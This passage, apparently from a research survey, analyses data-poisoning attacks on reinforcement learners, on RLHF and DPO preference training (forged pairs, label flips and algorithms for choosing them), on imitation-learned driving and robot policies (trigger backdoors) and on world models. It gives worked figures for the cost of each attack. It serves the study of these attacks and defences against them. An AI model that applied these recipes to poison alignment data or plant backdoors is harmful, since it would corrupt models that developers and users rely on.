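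The general theorem covers fewer cases than this example suggests. It guarantees that the adaptive attack takes polynomial time only when the attacker cares about the action in very few states, roughly the logarithm of the total number, and has a budget large enough that the cap never limits the attack. For fixed attacks, the exponential figure is an upper bound, which the row example illustrates, so it doesn't prove that they are slow everywhere.

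Honest teachers can use the same detour. Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, asked people to train a simulated dog to walk home from each of four tiles, starting from the tile next to the door. The optimal teacher, who sees the learner's table, needs 11 steps on average. People did worse, especially with learners that gave weight to distant rewards. A human attacker relying on intuition would presumably fall short of the proven rates too.

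### Beating every policy that differs in one state

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, consider an attacker who designs a false environment once and never changes it. In that environment, the target policy must earn at least ε more average reward per step than every other policy. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker needs to check only the policies that differ from the target in a single state. With 10 states and 3 actions, that means checking 20 policies instead of 59,048.

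The result assumes that every policy keeps visiting every state. Suppose every single-state change to the target policy lowers the average reward. Each replacement action is then worse than the target's action in that state, and making several replacements only combines their losses, so no rival beats the target. Because the target is better than any rival with several replacements, at least one of them can be undone to improve the rival. Repeating this step improves the policy each time until it differs from the target in a single state. The closest competitor is therefore always one of the 20 single-state changes.

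This also shows how much to change the rewards. If the attacker leaves rewards for target actions alone, the smallest sufficient cut to the reward for another action a in state s is

(ρ′ − ρ + ε)/μ′,

or zero if this is negative. Here ρ is the target's average reward, ρ′ is the average reward of the policy that differs only by taking a in s, and μ′ is the share of time that this second policy spends in s.

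In an example with two states and two actions, "left" leads to state 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise to state 2, whatever the current state, while "right" does the reverse. Each step taken in state 1 gives a reward of 1, and each step taken in state 2 gives 0. The best policy is always to go left, but the attacker wants the learner always to go right, with a margin of 0.1. This target policy averages a reward of 0.1 per step. A policy that goes left in only one state spends half its time in each state and averages 0.5, so the attacker must cut the reward for "left" by (0.5 − 0.1 + 0.1)/0.5 = 1 in both states.

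| Action in state 1, state 2 | Share of time in state 1 | Average reward before | Average reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right (target) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Left, right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Right, left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Left, left | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

The attacker checked only the two middle rows because the last row needed no separate check. Smaller changes would also work if the attacker could raise rewards for "right". Adding 0.5 to "right" and subtracting 0.5 from "left" gives the target 0.6 and its closest rivals 0.5. This is the better attack on a learner that computes its policy once from a stored description of the environment. Against a learner that collects rewards as it goes, the attacker would have to add 0.5 at every step, even after the learner had adopted the target. If the attacker only lowers rewards for "left", it doesn't have to change anything while the learner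 follows the target.

The attacker can change the transitions (where actions lead) instead of the rewards. Rakhsha and colleagues note that this is the more natural attack on a conversational system whose state is the conversation history. In their setting, an attacker can always succeed by poisoning rewards, but not always by poisoning transitions. If all rewards are equal, for instance, no change of transitions can make one policy better than another. In the two-state example, even if "left" always led to state 2, the policy that goes left only in state 1 would still earn 0.091 against the target's 0.1, so redirecting "left" alone cannot create a margin of 0.1. A longer version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), finds that changing rewards and transitions together is more efficient than changing either alone.

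### Attackers who do not know the learner

Whatever algorithm the learner uses, these attacks on rewards and transitions require only that its regret grow more slowly than time, so that it rarely departs from the policy that looks best. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves that an attacker can mislead every bandit algorithm with this property while the average effort per round shrinks toward zero. It also proves a matching lower bound on the effort required of attackers who do not know which algorithm the learner uses.

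*Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who doesn't know the environment either. The attacker faces a series of learners. It first replaces every reward with a coin flip, so that no action looks better than another and the learners explore everything. It then uses what it observes to work out which environments are plausible, and chooses reward changes that make learners adopt the target policy in all of them. With suitable settings, the total effort is not much more than that of an attacker who knows everything. But the first phase is conspicuous because it corrupts every reward, and it is worthwhile only if many learners follow.

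For neural networks, the evidence is experimental. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) proposes an attack on deep reinforcement learning that does not require knowing how the environment works. Rakhsha and colleagues report that the attack worked well against several standard algorithms, including PPO, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT.

Some environments resist reward poisoning even without a defense. The guarantee that poisoning is always possible assumes that the attacker can change the reward of each action in each state separately. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that estimate rewards from shared features, where changing one action's reward affects others. If the target action's features lie exactly halfway between those of two other actions, any linear reward gives the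 target the average of the other two rewards, so the target can never have a higher reward than both.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues turn this into a necessary and sufficient test. The test is whether some reward function of the permitted form makes the target action strictly best in every state that the target policy visits, without changing the rewards for target actions. If one exists, the attacker's average effort per episode can shrink towards zero. If not, some standard learners can be attacked successfully only with effort proportional to the number of episodes. The test also predicted which of several deep-learning environments were harder to poison, but it gives no guarantee there because it relies on a linear approximation.

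### Comparisons instead of rewards

The proofs above do not carry over directly to online preference training, in which a language model keeps producing responses and annotators keep comparing them, although it looks much like the problems they cover. The attackers in those proofs can alter any reward, whereas a malicious annotator controls only the comparisons they are assigned, and flipping a label makes a change of fixed size.

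The penalty for leaving the reference policy also invalidates the argument for logarithmic effort, which assumes that the learner almost entirely stops choosing other options. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, and false feedback makes the reward for the attacker's response 2β higher, where β is the strength of the penalty. The closed-form optimal policy still produces the other response about 12% of the time. An attacker who falsifies the feedback each time this happens must continue for as long as training lasts, so the total effort grows in proportion to time.

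## Proofs: how many false preferences force a chosen policy

A false comparison affects a language model less directly than a false reward does, because training must first turn the comparison into a reward model or a policy update. Nika and colleagues calculate how many false comparisons an attacker must add to a fixed dataset to force a target policy under both RLHF and DPO.

Nika and colleagues describe each response, together with its prompt, by a list of numbers called features, φ, whose length as a vector is at most 1. The reward is linear in these features, r = w·φ, and the reward model learns the weights w. The honest dataset contains n pairs. To find the smallest number of false pairs that suffices, they work out which weights lead the learner to the target policy and how many false pairs would teach the reward model any given weights. They then look for weights that lead to the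 target policy and take few false pairs to teach.

### Which rewards produce the target policy

Without a penalty for leaving the reference policy, RLHF produces a policy that always gives the response with the highest reward. The target response must therefore beat every alternative to the same prompt by some positive margin ε′:

w · (φ(target response) − φ(alternative)) ≥ ε′.

Rakhsha and colleagues showed that if the learner makes a sequence of decisions, the attacker again needs to check only the policies that differ from the target in one state. With S states and A actions, there are S(A − 1) such policies, and each gives one condition. Each condition keeps the weights on one side of a flat boundary, so together they enclose a region with flat faces, called a polytope.

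Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, each described by two features. The target response has features (1, 0), and the alternatives have (0, 1) and (0, 0). With a margin of 1, the conditions are w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ ≥ 1. The shortest weight vector that satisfies both is (1, 0). Shorter vectors take fewer examples to teach under Liu and Zhu's bound, which grows with the square of the weight vector's length.

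When training penalizes departures from the reference policy, the sizes of the gaps between rewards matter as well as the order of the rewards. If the target policy should give a response only 90% of the time, too large a gap would make the trained policy give it more often than that. With this penalty, the region of suitable weights has curved boundaries, which makes it harder to find the weights that require the fewest false preferences.

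### Why honest data raise the price

The reward model performs logistic regression on the difference x = φ(preferred) − φ(rejected), with a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² on large weights. As in the earlier proofs, the false pairs must cancel G, the gradient from the honest data and the penalty at the attacker's weights w\*. When w\*·G is positive, Liu and Zhu's argument carries over, and the attacker needs

w\*·G / 0.2785

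false pairs, rounded up. Identical copies of one suitable pair are enough.

Consider a single feature that measures how strongly a response promotes some product. In every honest pair, annotators preferred the response that scored 0.5 lower, so x = −0.5. The attacker wants a weight of 2, and λ = 1. At that weight, the reward model gives each honest choice a probability of only σ(2 × −0.5) = 0.269, so each honest pair contributes

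0.5 × (1 − 0.269) = 0.3655

to G. The penalty contributes λw\* = 2. With 100 honest pairs, G is 36.55 + 2 = 38.55, and the attacker needs 2 × 38.55 / 0.2785 = 276.9 pairs, which rounds up to 277.

| Honest pairs | G | w\*·G | False pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 15 |
| 100 | 38.55 | 77.11 | 277 |
| 1,000 | 367.53 | 735.06 | 2,640 |

For each additional honest pair, the attacker has to add about 2.6 false ones (0.731/0.2785). When there are 1,000 honest pairs, the attacker has to write nearly three quarters of the combined dataset.

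An attacker who only wants the learner to pick the more promotional response needs far fewer false pairs. Without a reference policy, the learner picks that response whenever the weight is positive, so a weight of 0.1 is enough. Since no feature vector is longer than 1, the two responses in a false pair can differ by up to 2. At a weight of 0.1, 100 honest pairs and the penalty contribute 25.72 to the gradient, and each false pair with a difference of 2 cancels 2/(1 + e^0.2) = 0.90. The attacker therefore needs 29 false pairs, or 22% of the combined data. A minority is enough because the responses in each false pair differ four times as much as those in an honest pair.

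Honest data can also reduce the number of false pairs the attacker needs. If ten honest pairs happened to favour the more promotional response by 0.5, an attacker aiming for a weight of 2 would need only 5 false pairs instead of 15. If the two responses in every honest pair were equally promotional, the honest data would not affect this weight, and the attacker would need 15 false pairs however many honest pairs there were. In this linear model, honest data also has no effect on the weight of a backdoor trigger that never occurs in it.

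### General bounds for RLHF

The exact count requires knowing G at the best target weights, which usually have no simple formula. Nika and colleagues therefore derive upper bounds. Without the reference penalty, the attacker needs at most

(2n + λ)/0.2785 × (k² + k‖w̄‖), where k = ε′√(SA)/σ,

rounded up. Here w̄ stands for the weights that the honest data alone would produce, and k limits how long the attacker's weights need to be. The number σ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of feature differences in the polytope conditions. It is small when the features barely separate the target policy from some alternative. If a target response and its only rival differ by 0.01 instead of 1, the weights must be 100 times as long to create the same margin.

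The attacker can choose the margin ε′. When there are no honest data to counteract, a small enough margin reduces the bound to a single pair. With honest data, shrinking the margin no longer does this. Short target weights require false pairs with very large feature differences, so for one-step decisions the theorem applies only to target weights of length at least 0.64.

With the reference penalty, the simplest bound for one-step decisions is

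(λ‖w\*‖² + 2n‖w\*‖)/0.2785,

again rounded up. It assumes the worst about every honest pair: a feature difference of length 2, pointing directly against the target, and a reward model that is completely wrong about it. In the example with 100 honest pairs, this gives 1,451, about five times the true count of 277.

In another version of the bound, the main term grows with β² and with the square of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the target and reference policies, less a tolerance. If the target policy almost always gives a response to which the reference policy assigns a probability of 0.1, the divergence is about 2.3. If the reference policy assigns it 0.001, the divergence is about 6.9. With the other quantities unchanged, this makes the term roughly nine times as large.

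This version is less reliable on the effect of honest data. The theorem includes a term proportional to n, but its proof in the appendix ends with n². The bound also becomes infinite if the honest pairs never vary in some direction, even though an attack in that direction needs the fewest false preferences, as the 15-pair example shows. The simpler bound better supports the conclusion that the number of false preferences needed grows at most linearly with the amount of honest data.

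### The price under DPO

DPO has no reward model, so Nika and colleagues put the linear assumption on the policy instead. In a log-linear policy, the probability of a response is proportional to exp(θ·ψ), where ψ is its feature vector and θ the policy's parameters. If the reference policy has the same form with parameters θ_ref, the loss on a pair with feature difference x becomes

log(1 + exp(−β(θ − θ_ref)·x)),

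and their learner adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖². This is logistic regression again, except that the learner measures everything from the reference policy. With no honest data, reaching a target θ\* exactly takes

λ‖θ\* − θ_ref‖²/0.2785

pairs, rounded up. Nika and colleagues round up to an even number because their construction gives half the pairs each label. They also let the attacker stop slightly short of the target, which reduces the distance in the formula.

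With n honest pairs, their lower bound is this number minus n, because in the attacker's best case every honest pair is one the attacker would have written anyway. Their upper bound grows with βn + λ and with the distance between the target policy and the policy that the honest data alone would produce.

### Is DPO harder to poison than RLHF?

Nika and colleagues divide the lower bound for DPO by the upper bound for RLHF and conclude that DPO becomes more resistant relative to RLHF as the target moves away from the reference policy. Suppose both methods use the same features and β = 0.1. Producing a given policy then requires reward weights equal to β(θ\* − θ_ref), so the reward weight of 2 from the example corresponds to a distance of 20 in DPO's parameters. The table shows the number of false pairs, ignoring the small tolerance.

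| Honest pairs | RLHF, exact | RLHF, upper bound | DPO, exact | DPO, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 15 | 1,437 | 1,436 |
| 100 | 277 | 1,451 | 1,699 | 1,336 |
| 1,000 | 2,640 | 14,379 | 4,062 | 436 |

With 100 honest pairs, the ratio of the bounds is 1,336/1,451, or 0.92. The theorem then guarantees only that DPO needs at least 0.92 times as many false pairs as RLHF, which doesn't establish that DPO is harder to poison. If the distance doubles to 40, the ratio rises to 1.93 and the theorem does establish this. If the distance is 5, the lower bound is negative, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

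The theorem also gives no useful bound when there is enough honest data, which in this case means 1,437 pairs or more at a distance of 20. Nika and colleagues respond that target policies often differ greatly from the reference policy in practice. But with λ = 1 and about 33,000 honest pairs, one for each of InstructGPT's comparison prompts, the distance would have to exceed 96 for the bound to be useful.

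In the exact counts, the gap between the two methods is about 1,422 pairs in every row, however much honest data there is. DPO has this advantage because the penalty λ acts on reward weights of length 2 in RLHF but on a parameter distance of 20 in DPO. At β = 1 the two lengths would be equal and the gap would vanish. Because the gap stays nearly constant, DPO's relative advantage falls from about 96 times to 1.5 times as honest data accumulate. DPO as Rafailov and colleagues defined it has no such penalty, and with λ = 0 the lower bound is zero. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about DPO itself, and experiments with language models are needed to settle the question.

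### Pairs that may not exist

All these counts assume that the attacker can find two responses with any required feature difference. In the example with 100 honest pairs, each of the 277 false pairs would need a difference of about 0.62 in the promotional feature and none in any other feature that the model uses. Real responses vary in length, tone and content at once. An attacker could try to cancel the unwanted differences across many pairs, but suitable text may not exist. Submitting 277 copies of one pair would also be easy to notice.

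The counts also assume the attacker knows everything about the learner and its data. Nika and colleagues leave open whether such attacks are feasible when rewards are not linear and policies are not log-linear.

### What a label flip does

An attacker who can only flip labels is limited to the pairs already in the dataset, and so does not need to find new responses. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analyse this attacker for DPO with log-linear policies. "Offline" means the learner trains on a dataset collected in advance.

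Their analysis rests on a simple property of the DPO loss. Let x be the feature difference between the preferred and rejected responses, and let p be the probability that the current policy implies for the recorded preference. The pair contributes −β(1 − p)x to the gradient. After a flip, it contributes βpx. The change is

βpx + β(1 − p)x = βx,

which does not depend on p. If the policy agrees with the original label at 73%, for instance, the flip removes a push of 0.27 towards that label and adds a push of 0.73 against it. At 50%, the two parts are equal, but their sum is still 1. Each flip therefore shifts the gradient by a fixed vector, and the attacker can calculate all of these vectors before training begins.

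Let g be the gradient of the honest training loss at the target policy. The attacker needs a set of flips whose shifts add up to −g, which is a subset-selection problem. If the available shifts were 3, 5 and 8, the attacker could reach 11 by flipping the pairs with shifts 3 and 8, but no set of flips would reach 10. Deciding whether a suitable set exists is NP-hard in general.

An attacker may not need to reach the target parameters exactly. Yang and colleagues prove that if the gradient left over at the target has length at most ε, the trained parameters lie within ε/m of the target, where m measures how sharply the loss curves. The penalty makes m at least λ, so with λ = 1, a leftover gradient of length 0.1 puts the trained parameters within 0.1 of the target.

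### A lower bound on the number of flips

Because feature vectors have length at most 1, the difference between two of them has length at most 2, and one flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β. If k flips cancel g exactly, then

‖g‖ ≤ 2βk, so k ≥ ‖g‖/(2β).

For a gradient of length 10, β = 0.1 and feature differences of length 2, the attacker needs at least 10/0.2 = 50 flips. If a leftover gradient of length 1 is acceptable, the minimum is 45. With feature differences of length 0.5 and no leftover gradient, the minimum is 200. The attacker may need more flips than this, because the bound assumes that every flip has the largest possible effect and points in exactly the right direction.

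A smaller β makes the attack harder mainly through the penalty term, which has no factor of β. Yang and colleagues infer that a smaller β also weakens each flip, so more flips may be needed to cancel a given gradient. But the honest pairs' contributions to g have the same factor of β as the flips, so at a given p the ratio between them does not change.

A linear reward model has the same property, without the factor β, so we can compare flips with injections in the product-promotion example. With 100 honest pairs, the attacker has to cancel a gradient of 38.55, and each flip contributes 0.5. That takes 77.1 flips, so 77 flips bring the weight very close to 2, whereas injection needs 277 new pairs. Fewer flips are needed because each one removes an opposing pair and adds a supporting one.

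But a dataset may have too few labels to flip. With only ten honest pairs, the gradient is 5.66 and the attacker would need 11.3 flips. Reversing all ten labels brings the weight only to about 1.57. An attacker who can inject data could still reach a weight of 2 by adding 41 new pairs.

Yang and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first theoretical analysis of label flips against offline RLHF. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) had already posed the problem of forcing a target policy through label flips at minimum cost, and studied lower and upper bounds on that cost. It simplifies the problem by treating each label as a probability that the attacker can change. The attacker can therefore flip a label partway, so the total can be a fraction such as 77.1 flips.

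### Finding the flips

Yang and colleagues propose two algorithms for choosing which labels to flip. The lattice algorithm relaxes the problem by allowing any whole-number multiple of each shift, so it can use established methods for finding a nearby point in a regular grid. It adds a penalty that discourages multiples other than 0 and 1 and favours small sets of flips. If the penalty is too large, the algorithm flips too few labels and misses the target. Yang and colleagues prove that no single penalty setting works for every dataset.

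With a fixed budget of flips, the greedy algorithm repeatedly picks the pair whose shift lines up best with the part of the target not yet cancelled. It is much faster, but similar pairs can cause it to choose the wrong flips. It is guaranteed to find the right ones only if the shifts point in sufficiently different directions, and this requirement tightens as the number of flips grows. If all shifts have equal length, a guarantee for 10 flips requires every pairwise correlation to be below 1/19, or about 0.05.

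They tested both algorithms on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, a public collection of preferences between responses. They used DistilBERT, a small language model whose weights they kept fixed, to turn responses into vectors of 768 features, and trained a log-linear DPO policy on 20,000 pairs. They then took small subsets, chose preferences at random to flip, and set the target to the policy those flips would produce. The algorithms had to recover the flips. This guarantees that a solution exists, which an attacker with a particular harmful policy in mind could not assume.

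On subsets of 50 pairs with 7 planted flips, the lattice algorithm found nearly all the flips when the penalty was small, but recovery fell sharply once the penalty passed a threshold close to the one the theory predicts. Tests of the greedy algorithm used 401 pairs with 10 planted flips. On a random subset, the highest correlation between two shifts was 0.81, and the algorithm made more wrong choices as its budget grew. On a subset selected for dissimilar pairs, the highest correlation was 0.26, and the algorithm found more of the planted flips and often cancelled almost the entire gradient after about ten choices. The guarantee covers only one flip on the random subset and two on the dissimilar one, so the algorithm can work with many more flips than the guarantee covers.

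In a comparison on 50 pairs, both algorithms found all 7 flips. The lattice algorithm took 0.69 seconds and the greedy one 0.00014 seconds. Retraining with the flipped labels, 14% of the total, produced a policy at a distance of 0.224 from the one trained on clean data. If this distance is an average over prompts, as Nika and colleagues define it, the attack shifted about 11 percentage points of probability per prompt.

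Yang and colleagues also report that policies trained on the recovered flips differed by only about 0.012 from policies trained on the planted ones. This is weak evidence that the algorithms found the right flips, because the difference changed little even at penalty settings where the lattice algorithm missed many of them. They attribute this small change to the small training subsets, on which different sets of flips can produce similar policies.

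### Flips in a neural network

This analysis assumes that the attacker knows the feature map and that training changes only the weights on those fixed features. When a developer trains a whole neural network, the features change as well. Yang and colleagues show that a flip's effect on the gradient can still be calculated exactly, but it now depends on the network's current weights. An attacker could calculate this effect at the target weights and choose flips that make the gradient zero there. As with other attacks on neural networks, training might still end at different weights.

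In two-stage RLHF, even exact control over the weights of a linear reward model does not guarantee the same control over the language model's answers, because reinforcement learning must still turn the rewards into a policy. The closed-form policy assumes that this step finds the true optimum. In practice, the result also depends on the optimiser and on which policies the network can represent.

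## Demonstrations: the smallest teaching sets and the poisoning experiments

A preference label ranks one response above one other, while a demonstrated action ranks one action above every alternative the demonstrator had. A single demonstration can therefore give a learner more information, which makes demonstrations efficient both for teachers who choose them well and for attackers who supply false ones.

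### What one action reveals about the reward

In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner looks for a reward function that explains the demonstrations. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a delivery robot that takes two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud. An observer can infer that the robot's reward function penalises crossing the mud at least as much as two extra steps. If the robot later walks through mud to save four steps, the observer can also infer that the penalty is no greater than that for four steps.

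Suppose again that the reward is linear in features, w·φ. If the demonstrator takes action a in state s, then for every alternative action b the weights must satisfy

w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0,

where μ(s, a) is the discounted total of each feature that the demonstrator can expect after taking a in s and acting optimally from then on. Each condition rules out half of the space of possible weights.

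Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the set of all reward weights that make a policy optimal its behavioral equivalence class. A teacher can't convey the exact weights, because doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The teacher only needs to rule out the weights outside the class.

Their example is a grid with two rows and three columns. The top left cell ends the episode, the top middle cell is grey and the other five cells are white. Each white cell on the route, including the last, gives a reward of w₀, the grey cell gives w₁, and the discount factor is 0.9. From the top right cell, the short route to the end crosses the grey cell. The long route goes down, along the bottom row and up again. The teacher's policy takes the long route, which is at least as good as the short one if

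w₀(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴) ≥ w₀ + 0.9w₁ + 0.9²w₀,

or 2.539w₀ ≥ w₁. This condition and w₀ ≤ 0 together define the whole class. If a white cell costs 1, for instance, the grey cell must cost at least 2.539.

A demonstration from the top right cell gives the learner both conditions that define the class, so the smallest teaching set contains one trajectory. A demonstration that starts in the bottom right cell and runs left along the bottom row reveals less. A path through the grey cell would be equally long, so the learner can infer only that the grey cell is no better than a white one.

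### Covering the half-spaces

Larger problems need several demonstrations. Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, chose them one at a time, adding the demonstration that most reduced the volume of weights still possible. They estimated this volume by drawing random weights and counting how many satisfied the conditions set by the demonstrations so far. Such estimates become unreliable when there are many features. The method can also stop too early. If a teacher demonstrates two equally good actions in the same state, the two conditions leave only weights that make the actions exactly equal. These weights form a flat slice with zero volume, so the method measures no remaining uncertainty even though the slice contains many different rewards.

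Brown and Niekum avoid computing volumes by treating the task as a set-cover problem. Their algorithm lists the half-spaces that define the teacher's class and removes the redundant ones. It then works out which half-spaces each possible demonstration covers, and repeatedly picks the demonstration that covers the most half-spaces not yet covered. They compared the methods on 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight features, using single actions as demonstrations.

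| Method | Demonstrated actions | States with a wrong action | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 31.4% | 568 s |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 18.6% | 10,291 s |
| Set cover | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1 s |
| Random choice | 17.7 | 10.1% | negligible |

The volume method found smaller sets, but they were too small to teach the policy. Random demonstrations did better than the volume method but left about 15 times as many errors as a set-cover selection of nearly the same size.

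Brown and Niekum describe their algorithm as a (1 − 1/e)-approximation when demonstrations contain no errors. That factor, about 63%, normally describes how much a greedy algorithm covers with a fixed number of choices, relative to the best possible coverage. The standard guarantee for greedy set cover is that it covers everything using at most a logarithmic factor more choices than the minimum.

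The result also depends on how the learner interprets demonstrations. Set-cover teaching assumes that the learner compares each demonstrated action with every other action available at that moment. Lee and colleagues argue that people instead compare the demonstration with the whole route they had expected. When the researchers chose demonstrations on this basis, people did better on hard tests but worse on easy ones.

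Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, express demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops in the same half-space form. Demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards most when feedback was limited to five items of a single type, but comparisons narrowed them most when feedback was unlimited, because they can rank any two trajectories. An attacker who can contribute only a few items would presumably achieve more with false demonstrations than with false comparisons.

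### One misleading trajectory on the same grid

Brown and Niekum leave malicious demonstrations to future work, but their conditions are enough to work out an example by hand. Suppose the true penalty is 1 for a white cell and 4 for the grey cell. From the top right, the total penalty is then 4.10 for the long route and 5.41 for the short route. An attacker supplies one trajectory that takes the short route.

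A learner that trusts this trajectory infers that the grey cell costs at most 2.539, which rules out the true cost of 4. The remaining possibilities depend on the honest data.

| Honest demonstration | Possible cost of the grey cell | Best route from the top right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 to 2.539 | Short |
| From the bottom right | 1 to 2.539 | Short |
| From the top right | Exactly 2.539 | Tie |

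(The lower limit of 0.1 arises because, if the grey cell cost less, staying in it forever would be cheaper than paying for the final cell.)

In the second row, the false trajectory is consistent with the honest one, so a search for contradictions would find nothing. In the third row, the two trajectories conflict, and the only remaining possibility is that both routes are equally good. The volume method of Cakmak and Lopes would give an uncertainty of zero here, although neither demonstrator meant to teach that answer.

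A learner that allows for occasional errors would instead weigh the two trajectories by how often each appears. Suppose it has 100 honest demonstrations, spread evenly over the five possible starting cells. Only 20 start at the top right, and none of the others pass through that cell. The attacker needs a majority only among demonstrations that cover the relevant choice, so about 21 false trajectories, or 17% of the combined data, would make the learner favour the short route.

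### A backdoor in a driving policy

In a backdoor attack, honest demonstrations may never show what to do when the trigger appears, because they don't contain it. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) tested such an attack on behaviour cloning in a car-racing simulator. The policy takes an image of the track and outputs one of five actions: accelerate, brake, steer left, steer right or do nothing. A trained driving agent supplied the demonstrations.

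The attacker added a small patch of pixels to some images in which the demonstrator accelerated, but did not change the recorded actions. This is a clean-label attack, so a reviewer who checked only the actions would find nothing wrong.

Altering 5% of the acceleration images, or 2.31% of the whole dataset, was enough to implant a backdoor. A policy trained on this data accelerated in 96% of images that contained a high-contrast patch, compared with a base rate of 31%. With a less conspicuous patch of random noise, the rate was 80%. Without the trigger, the two policies earned average rewards of 839 and 837, compared with 841 for a policy trained on clean data, so ordinary driving tests would not have revealed either backdoor.

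Reward collapsed only when the attacker marked most of the acceleration images. Kalra and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The policy may also have learned to accelerate only when the patch was present, since few unmarked examples of acceleration were left.

They then limited the attacker to 100 triggered steps per run and compared two ways of timing them.

| Patch | No trigger | Random steps | Chosen steps |
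|---|---|---|---|
| High-contrast | 833 | 795 | −4,732 |
| Noise | 858 | 842 | 577 |

At the chosen steps, the policy was almost certain of some action other than accelerating. (The paper's discussion calls these states of high uncertainty, but the rule it describes selects states of low uncertainty.) Accelerating does little harm on a straight road but can take the car off the track in a sharp bend. The demonstrations don't cover what to do off the track, so the policy makes further errors. The figure of −4,732 is imprecise, with a standard error of 1,179, but the drop is far too large to be chance.

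This attacker has to alter the camera images as the car drives and read the policy's action probabilities to choose when to do so. An attacker who could only place an object beside the road would have much less control over timing.

### Robots that follow written instructions

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers often adapt them to a task by behaviour cloning, and some use demonstrations that strangers have contributed to public datasets.

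Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, adapted a small model of this kind to a real, low-cost robot arm that had to place a brick on a marked square. To 320 clean episodes they added one or three poisoned ones, in which the instruction contained a trigger word and the recorded actions held the arm in a fixed pose. After training with three poisoned episodes, the arm failed in all 90 trials with the trigger word. After training with only one, it succeeded in 6.7% of such trials. Its success rate on normal instructions stayed near 50% in both cases.

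However, a model trained only on honest episodes also did worse when the word appeared, succeeding 27.8% of the time. The unfamiliar word therefore causes part of the drop, and the single false episode accounts only for the fall from 27.8% to 6.7%. The experiment also covers only one task, one model and one trigger word.

Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *State Backdoor*, used the robot arm's starting position as the trigger. Their attacker can change the training data but knows nothing about the model, and uses a substitute model to search for a starting position that is effective but looks normal. The attack made the robot fail more than 90% of the time across five models and five real tasks. To trigger the attack, someone has to set the arm to that position before it starts work. Guo and colleagues suggest that a maintenance technician could do this.

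Both attacks only make the robot fail. Making it carry out a different task from start to finish is harder. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) attempted this in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, with 1% false demonstrations and a physical object as the trigger. In simulation, their robots completed the attacker's task in 78.2% of trials, averaged over four models and four groups of tasks. The strongest earlier attack they tested, from *AttackVLA* (2025), managed 15.5%. It replaces the recorded movements in poisoned demonstrations with a sequence the attacker chose. Earlier attacks were much better at disrupting the original task than at completing the attacker's. In one setting, an attack made 94.2% of the original tasks fail but completed only 35.6% of the attacker's.

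Huang and colleagues also trained a real robot arm on 200 honest and two false demonstrations for each of four tasks. With the trigger in view, the arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed the instructed task in 72. The 72 failures overstate the trigger's effect, because the arm also failed the instructed task in 32 of 80 trials without the trigger.

The attacker in this study controls the training procedure as well as the data. The attacker trains separate sets of weights on the honest and false demonstrations, then merges them, so that the honest majority doesn't outweigh the false examples. A contributor who could only upload data couldn't do this, and might need more than 1%.

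### Learned world models

Some robots and game-playing agents plan with a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the result of each action. An attacker can influence such an agent's behaviour without demonstrating any bad action, by changing the results it predicts.

*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) comes closest to optimal teaching theory. Hu, Sun and Zheng start from a two-level optimisation problem, as Mei and Zhu do, but split it into two stages because solving it directly is intractable. The attacker first searches for a target world model that leads to bad plans while staying close to the true dynamics. It then changes the recorded outcomes of at most 500 of 5,000 transitions, so that training on them pushes the victim's model toward the target.

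The table shows average returns on three simulated tasks. The last column gives the result if the attacker could install the target model directly.

| Task | No attack | Random changes | Optimised changes | Target installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog running | 637 | 607 | 478 | 270 |
| Humanoid walking | 868 | 826 | 775 | 307 |
| Pushing an object | 1,784 | 1,476 | 1,641 | 1,464 |

Data poisoning achieved 43% of the target model's damage in the first task and 17% in the second. In the third, random changes did more harm than optimised ones. The attacker in these tests knew the victim's weights, so a lack of information doesn't explain the modest results. Hu and colleagues point out that their first stage doesn't account for how hard a target model will be to reach through data.

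World models can also turn harmless-looking data into harmful data. In *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026) consider a supplier who makes barely visible changes to videos of safe robot behaviour. A policy trained directly on the videos would be safe, but if a developer uses a world model to generate extra training data from them, the changes distort that data. In a simple simulated control task, altering 5% of the starting images planted a backdoor without reducing ordinary performance.

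For robot manipulation, Rathbun and colleagues tested only whether the generated videos showed a dangerous action. The share that did ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the object, the camera position and how specific the prompt was. The generated data was too unreliable to train a robot policy, so they did not complete this attack.

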